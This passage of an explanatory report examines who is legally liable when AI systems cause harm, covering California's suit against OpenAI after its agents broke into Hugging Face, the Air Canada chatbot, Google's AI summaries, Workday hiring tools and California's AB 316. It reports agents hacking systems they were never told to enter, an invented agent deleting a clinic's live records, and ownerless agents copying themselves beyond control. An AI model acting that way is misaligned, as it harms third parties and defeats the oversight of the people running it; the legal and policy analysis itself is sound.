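California's attorney general filed a separate suit on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested its technology "without the safeguards and monitoring necessary to adequately protect the public", according to AFP's *California Sues OpenAI Over Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The alleged knowledge concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, not the break-in, and is much easier to prove because OpenAI has already published that it reduced the safeguards. The state wants OpenAI to change its business practices, according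 to Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" (Stanciuc, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*). The objection is understandable because other developers have had similar incidents, but it doesn't show that OpenAI's own precautions were adequate. By early December 2026, there was no sign of a criminal charge or a settlement.

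### How the descriptions steer policy

Politicians have tended to describe the incident in terms that suit the remedy they want:

| Description | Who used it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The models went rogue | Representative Ted Lieu | A kill switch |
| A model broke out | Senator Maria Cantwell | Federal testing of the most advanced models |
| The tools did what they were told | Ferguson | Enforcing existing law against companies |
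| "If you break it, you pay for it" | Senator Josh Hawley | New liability for companies |

*AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026) treats the models' growing ability to escape as the problem, so it proposes a way to shut them down. Cantwell's statement, published by the Senate Commerce Committee, similarly calls for tests that would reveal dangerous abilities. Hawley starts from the damage instead, and he and Senator Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026).

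Controls on models and duties on companies are compatible. A kill switch works only if a company installs it, maintains it and has someone ready to use it, and the threat of liability gives the company a reason to do so. OpenAI acknowledged that its stricter controls after the incident slowed its research, so a developer that competes on speed may be tempted to relax such controls. Liability alone isn't enough either, because it usually takes effect after the damage, and a company may be unable to pay for a very large loss.

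Taken literally, both "rogue" and "tool" can also help a company avoid responsibility. If the agents went rogue, the company can argue nobody could have controlled them, although California has barred defendants from relying on an AI's autonomy in this way. If agents only do what they are told, the company can point out it never told them to enter Hugging Face. Ferguson clearly doesn't intend that result, but it follows from his claim about instructions. Critics of OpenAI would have a better case if they accepted that the agents chose the means and asked why the company didn't stop them sooner, given what its staff had already seen.

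The sharper disagreement is about whether Congress needs to act, and people who agree about agency can disagree about this. Ferguson thinks existing law should be tried first. Ohm agrees that agents aren't independent of the companies that make them, but he wants new legislation, including strict liability when agents cause death, physical injury or damage to critical infrastructure. That liability might not have covered the July intrusion, since it injured nobody. Hawley's position puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

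Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that companies may never disclose many of the incidents their agents cause, a problem that affects all of these proposals. A legal duty to report each incident, including the agents' instructions, their actions and the safeguards in force, would help regulators decide which controls work and make it harder for the next developer to say it had no warning.

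## Courts and statutes that assign an AI system's acts to companies

Well before the Hugging Face intrusion, courts had begun to decide whether a company is responsible for what its AI system does. The early cases concerned more ordinary harms, such as a wrong answer about a refund.

### A chatbot's wrong answer

In 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and apply for the discount afterwards. It also linked to the airline's policy, which required passengers to apply before they travelled. When Air Canada refused to refund the difference, Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

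In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal ordered the airline to pay Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including fees. According to the Canadian law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and carelessly gave him wrong information through the chatbot, and that he relied on that information and lost money.

Air Canada said it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and didn't explain why. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The case is best known for that argument, though the airline may not have made it in those words. Later accounts, including the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), present the tribunal's wording as the airline's own. The argument Air Canada did make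 was no stronger, because companies are normally liable for what their human representatives tell customers at work.

The tribunal apparently had no evidence about how the chatbot worked, and it held that a chatbot's answer is no different from information on a static web page. But Moffatt also had to show that it was reasonable to rely on the answer, which depends on what people can expect of chatbots. If everyone knew that airline chatbots invent policies, a later customer might find this harder to show. Tribunals have good reason to be careful with the argument that a customer should have known the chatbot was unreliable, because an airline shouldn't be able to escape liability by running a notoriously bad one.

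### Google's AI summaries

A German court has since applied a similar idea to Google, whose AI made false claims about a publishing house. When people typed the publisher's name into Google, the search engine suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, anyone who accepted the suggestion saw an AI Overview, a summary that Google's AI writes above the search results. According to the summary, the publisher was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscription traps and often changed its name. The first source cited was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher. The publisher complained on 2 February, but a similar summary appeared eight days later.

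On 28 May, Munich Regional Court I (2026) ordered Google not to repeat most of these claims about the publisher and its subsidiary. Each violation can cost Google up to €250,000. The order is an interim injunction, which protects the plaintiffs without finally settling the dispute.

German law treats a search engine that merely lists other people's pages as an indirect participant in any harm those pages cause, and requires it to act only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. Google argued that this rule also covered its summaries, since they automatically displayed information from other websites. The company also said that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links, and that the summary had disappeared after a machine-learning update.

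The court held Google directly liable instead, because the summary had its own wording and structure and contained claims found on none of the linked pages. Earlier rulings had protected search engines because the internet would be unusable without them, but people can find pages without an AI summary. The court also noted that Google could compare a summary with its sources. Users' ability to check the links didn't excuse Google, since German press law already holds newspapers liable for a false front-page claim even if the article inside corrects it. If Google weren't liable, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because no website had made the false claims.

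The judges treated the summary as Google's own statement. When they considered free expression, however, they gave Google's interest in expressing an opinion less weight because an algorithm had produced the summary and it wasn't anybody's conviction, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*. The two positions are consistent if liability rests on control of what gets published, although Google could complain that it has the duties of a speaker but not the full protection.

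The court did not ask how often the summaries are wrong. In *AI and Liability* (2026), the security expert Bruce Schneier cites tests that found mistakes about 10% of the time. He calculates that Google produces 16,000 wrong summaries a second, which is too high because it assumes that every search produces a summary. A publisher that Google falsely links to fraud has the same claim whether the error rate is 10% or 0.1%. The court did hold against Google that it could check what its AI writes. As models get better at comparing a text with its sources, such checks will cost less, and companies will have less excuse for leaving them out.

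Google said on 12 June that it would appeal (Reuters, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*, 2026). In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (2026), Vetrugno thinks German courts are converging on the Munich view and expects the Federal Court of Justice to address the question in a different case, from Hamm.

The convergence is incomplete. SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026) describes a Berlin ruling of 1 June on AI Overviews that pointed shoppers to cheap imitations of branded perfumes. The court held that Google wasn't itself using the perfume maker's trademarks, partly because the summaries stayed close to the pages they linked to. Trademark and defamation claims involve different legal questions, but the two rulings suggest that Google's risk grows as its summaries depart from their sources.

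### When a software vendor is an "agent"

Air Canada and Google both offered their AI directly to the public. It is less obvious who should be held responsible when one company sells an AI tool and another uses it. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty with a disability, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that screened applicants with Workday's software. All of them rejected him, often within minutes. In February 2023 he sued Workday, not the employers.

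US laws against job discrimination cover employers and "any agent" of an employer. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin let Mobley pursue the claim that Workday was such an agent, but dismissed the claim that it was an employment agency, as Seyfarth's *Mobley v. Workday* (2024) reports. She also dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination. The remaining claims allege disparate impact, meaning that a practice disproportionately excludes a protected group. They don't require Mobley to show that Workday or its software meant to discriminate.

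In law, unlike in computer science, an agent is a party that agrees to act on another's behalf and under the other's control, as an estate agent does for a seller. In this case, the employers' alleged agent is the company Workday, and the software is only the means by which it acts. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency*, an influential summary of US common law, treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, not as an agent.

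A simple formula that ranks CVs could therefore make its vendor a legal agent, though no engineer would call the formula an AI agent. Schneier mixes the legal and technical meanings of "agent" when he writes that AI agents are agents of whoever deploys them and that the law should treat them that way. His conclusion that deployers should be liable doesn't depend on treating AI systems as legal agents, since a company can be liable for how it uses a tool.

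Workday's liability still depends partly on what its software does. Judge Lin allowed the claim because Workday's tools allegedly took part in the decision by recommending some candidates and rejecting others, instead of applying the employers' criteria by rote. Under this rule, the case for treating a vendor as an agent gets stronger as its software makes more of the decision, regardless of how accurate the software is.

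Workday's customers can't inspect its scoring rules, so it is debatable whether they control it in the way agency law requires. Chang (2026), in *Algorithm as Agent*, argues that they do, because they can reconfigure or disable features, overrule results and end the contract. The right to end the contract is weak evidence of control, since a customer can usually drop any supplier. Chang's other criterion, how much weight the vendor's product carries in the decision, is more useful. It would cover a scoring tool but not a plain database.

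The case against Workday began in 2023 and is still at an early stage. In May 2025, Judge Lin provisionally allowed older applicants to bring their age discrimination claims together, and more than 15,000 have joined. Workday must also face claims under California law, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). On 10 November 2026, the company asked the judge to break up the age group and not to allow further class actions that could include millions of people. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that the hearing is set for 9 March 2027. No court has yet found that the tools discriminated or that Workday was the employers' agent.

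Workday argues that recruiters make the decisions and that most of those who joined the lawsuit have no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It also points out that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that hadn't. This is weak evidence that the feature had no effect, because most applications fail anyway, and a tool could put older applicants at a disadvantage without changing what most of them experience. Comparing success rates by age, with and without the feature, would be much more informative, but Workday says the data it handed over don't include age.

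### California bars the autonomy defence

California has legislated against the argument that the tribunal attributed to Air Canada. Under *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue in a civil case that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The defendant can still raise any other defence, present evidence about causation or foreseeability, and show that another person or entity was at fault.

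AB 316 doesn't make anyone newly liable, because the plaintiff still has to prove every part of the claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee knew of no defendant who had won by arguing that an AI system acted autonomously, and described the bill as barring that defense in advance. Business groups worried that judges would read the bill as excluding all evidence about how an AI system behaved. The final text largely resolves that objection by listing the evidence that is permitted.

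Judges still have to distinguish between two similar arguments, however. A company can't argue that the AI acted on its own, but it can argue that nobody could have expected the AI to do what it did, and the same logs might support both arguments. A judge may have to tell jurors that they can use the logs to decide what the company should have foreseen, but not to shift responsibility from the company to the AI.

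Mills (2026) reports in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* that a Connecticut law has, since 1 October, barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims. Other states may adopt similar laws.

### An agent deletes a clinic's records

An invented case shows how AB 316 works. Harrow, a California software company, stores patient records for small clinics and uses an AI agent to clean up its databases. The agent mistakes 12,000 of one clinic's records for duplicates and deletes them. The clinic spends $150,000 rebuilding them from paper files and sues Harrow for negligence.

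| Harrow's argument | Under AB 316 |
|---|---|
| The agent decided by itself to delete the records | Barred |
| A disk failure had already destroyed the records | Allowed, as evidence about causation |
| Nobody could have expected the agent to delete live records | Allowed, as evidence about foreseeability |
| The model's developer hid a known fault from Harrow | Allowed, as evidence of another company's fault |
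| The clinic had ignored Harrow's instructions to keep a backup | Allowed, as evidence of the clinic's fault |

The barred argument may be true, since nobody at Harrow told the agent to delete those records. It fails because the legislature has decided that this fact doesn't excuse the company.

The agent's abilities and tendencies become relevant again when the parties argue about foreseeability. If the agent tried to delete live records in four of the 2,000 test jobs Harrow ran before release, the rate is 0.2%. At that rate, Harrow should expect about 60 attempts in a month of 30,000 jobs, so it can hardly call one of them a surprise. The clinic has to show only that this kind of harm was reasonably foreseeable, not that Harrow could have predicted which records the agent would delete or why.

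A clean test would only partly help Harrow. If it found no attempts in 2,000 jobs, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.15% at 95% confidence, or 45 attempts a month. The clinic could also point to publicised accidents at other companies, such as the deletion of PocketOS's database in April 2026. If Harrow ran no tests, it couldn't rely on its ignorance, because a court asks what a reasonable company in its position would have known.

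Capability can also help the defence. Harrow might show that the agent makes fewer mistakes than the employees who used to do the work, so using it was reasonable. But the clinic could accept this and still argue that Harrow should have kept deleted files for thirty days, a cheap precaution that would have prevented the loss whether the agent or an employee made the mistake.

AB 316 also does not affect any defence unrelated to AI, such as a contract that caps what Harrow owes or the limits on negligence claims for purely financial losses.

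### Laws about AI personhood

AB 316 doesn't mention legal personhood, but other legislatures have addressed it directly. The main laws and proposals are:

| Law or proposal | Content | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | Denies personhood to AI | In force |
| North Dakota, 2023 | Excludes AI from the legal definition of a person | In force |
| Utah, 2024 | Forbids government bodies to grant or recognise personhood for AI | In force |
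| Ohio House Bill 469, 2025 | Would declare AI nonsentient and deny it personhood | Bill |
| European Parliament resolution, 2017 | Asked the European Commission to consider "electronic persons" | Not binding, never adopted as law |

The laws in force are weak evidence of what legislators thought AI could do. Idaho's denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and elements of the environment in a single sentence, and Utah's list also includes land, plants and bodies of water. Legislators passed both largely in response to campaigns for the legal rights of nature.

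Ohio's more specific bill would prevent an AI from owning property, running a company or marrying, and would generally make its owner or user responsible for any harm it causes. The bill lapses at the end of 2026 unless both chambers pass it first. It is the only one of these measures to declare that AI lacks a mind. The bill's other provisions don't depend on that declaration, because a legislature can hold owners liable for an AI's mistakes whether or not it is sentient. Legal personhood doesn't depend on sentience either, since companies are legal persons and nobody thinks they have feelings.

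The European Parliament also considered legal status for robots mainly as a way to compensate people for damage. Its 2017 resolution on robotics asked the Commission to study several options, including compulsory insurance, a compensation fund and, in the long run, making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons" responsible for repairing the damage they cause. In 2020 the Parliament took the opposite position, that AI systems don't need legal personality.

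A robot with the legal status of an electronic person could pay victims only if someone gave it money or insurance. If victims could claim nothing beyond that, the robot would work like a company with limited liability. Its maker would lose nothing more once the money ran out, so makers would have an incentive to set aside as little as possible. A law requiring makers to buy insurance would give victims the same access to it without creating a new kind of legal person.

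### The withdrawn EU directive

In September 2022, the European Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have kept the ordinary requirement of fault but made fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant showed that a company had broken a relevant duty, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach led to the AI's harmful output, unless the company proved otherwise.

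The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims based on fault. A claimant who can't find out what happened inside an AI system may lose even if the company was careless.

A separate EU directive on defective products remains in place. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products sold after 9 December 2026. People can claim compensation for injury, property damage and the loss of private data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they can't claim for the loss of data they use professionally. Harrow's clinic couldn't have claimed under it. Manufacturers can generally avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, so what people know about AI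 will matter under this law too.

### The case for ignoring capability

Most of these rules assign a system's acts to a company regardless of how intelligent or autonomous the system is. One reason is that accepting autonomy as an excuse would reward carelessness. A company that gave its agent broad permissions and no supervisor would then have a better defence than one that checked every step. Schneier adds that companies would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI just to avoid paying for mistakes.

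Companies also have money and insurance, and can change how a system works. Patients and customers usually lack the records needed to show what an AI did, let alone whether it had intentions. The Munich publisher won without needing a theory of machine minds, and trials that required one would be slow, expensive and hard to decide consistently. These rules also don't depend on Ferguson's comparison of agents to hammers, since a company could be liable even if its agent were as independent as an employee.

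Schneier's comparison with human staff supports less than he suggests. He writes that a doctor who gave dangerously wrong advice would be liable for malpractice. But doctors are liable only if they fall below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor, and many wrong diagnoses meet that standard. Treating an AI like a human doctor would therefore make its error rate relevant. Making its deployer pay for every error would be a stricter rule that needs a separate argument. Schneier accepts that liability could make many current uses of agents commercially unattractive.

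### Unforeseeable harm, missing owners and chains of agents

Negligence law can leave a victim uncompensated when nobody could have foreseen the harm. Suppose Harrow tested its agent thoroughly, limited its permissions and kept backups, but the agent found an unknown flaw in the backup system and deleted the backups too. Harrow might not be negligent, and AB 316 wouldn't change that. The clinic would then bear the whole loss, which is the legal counterpart of what philosophers call the responsibility gap.

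Strict liability would fill the gap by making Harrow pay even if it was not at fault. This is defensible because Harrow profits from the agent and can spread the cost over all its customers. But an insurer needs some idea of how often such losses happen to set a sensible price, and it may have no relevant records for a new kind of system.

Assigning an AI system's acts to a company is harder when the system has no owner. Someone could download a model, remove its safeguards and run it anonymously on rented computers. AB 316 restricts what a defendant can argue, so it doesn't help a victim who can't find a defendant. The developer may be traceable, but it will say that it had no control over what a stranger did with a copy.

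Long chains of agents create too many possible defendants. In *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person who gives a task to an agent, which distributes the work among thousands of subagents. By the end, no human can easily reconstruct who decided what. If four companies ran the subagents, each might show that its own part worked as designed.

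In many such cases, courts could let the victim claim full damages from the company that started the chain, which could then recover shares from the others. That company chose its suppliers and can require them to keep logs. A homeowner has a similar arrangement with a builder who hires subcontractors. This works less well if the first agent picks new subagents for every task, because the company then has no contract requiring most of their suppliers to keep logs.

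### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Weinstock and two colleagues at Harvard, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain, propose a framework that separates systems with an owner from those without one. They take it from medieval English law, which treated dogs, dangerous animals with owners, foxes and wolves differently. They ask how much risk a system poses and whether a person or organisation can be held accountable for it:

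| | Accountable owner | No accountable owner |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk | Pomeranian: a city's chatbot for small businesses | Fox: an open model that thousands of developers copy and modify |
| High risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earn money and create more agents |

In an analogy that compares AI systems to animals, the owner of a Pomeranian corrects its mistakes and compensates anyone it harms. Pit bulls need closer regulation, but their owners are still liable. The law would mostly tolerate foxes, although someone who deliberately released a malicious model, or was extremely careless, could still be liable. Wolves, which medieval communities tried to exterminate, represent systems for which nobody may be responsible under existing law.

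The framework's main strength is that it separates the cases ordinary liability can handle from those it can't. Moffatt, the Munich publisher and Harrow's clinic all had an owner to sue, so making the owner pay was enough. A wolf has no owner, so larger damages would achieve nothing and governments have to act before the harm happens. Under the framework, a system's capability can also affect how strictly the law regulates it, but it doesn't excuse the owner.

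The categories are less clear in practice. Farrar gives the July intrusion into Hugging Face as a version of the wolf scenario. But OpenAI was running those agents, it eventually stopped them, and California has sued it over them, so they were closer to escaped pit bulls. The framework fits this case poorly because it describes "domestication" as how well a system responds to the person or company using it, which is different from whether someone can be held accountable. An agent can ignore its owner's wishes even when the owner is known, and the owner should still pay.

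A system's risk is also hard to judge. Farrar's example of a Pomeranian is New York City's MyCity chatbot, which told employers they could take a share of workers' tips and fire people for reporting sexual harassment. Each answer posed a small risk, but thousands of employers could have followed the same bad advice. A fox can become a wolf if someone connects the model to a bank account and lets it copy itself. Regulators would have to classify each use of a model and reclassify it as models improve.

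English common law later made the keeper of a normally tame animal liable for its attack if he knew that this particular animal tended to attack. The keeper of a naturally dangerous animal was liable even without such knowledge. This rule fits AI well because copies of a model share most of their tendencies. An accident at one company is therefore a warning to every other company that uses the same model, whereas people could learn little about other dogs from one dog's first bite.

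The most useful thing a legislature could do about ownerless AI systems is to prevent them. It could require every high-risk agent to have a registered and insured operator, and require companies that rent out computing power to check the registration before running the agent. Some people would evade the rule, so a compensation fund like the one the European Parliament suggested in 2017 could pay victims who have nobody to sue.
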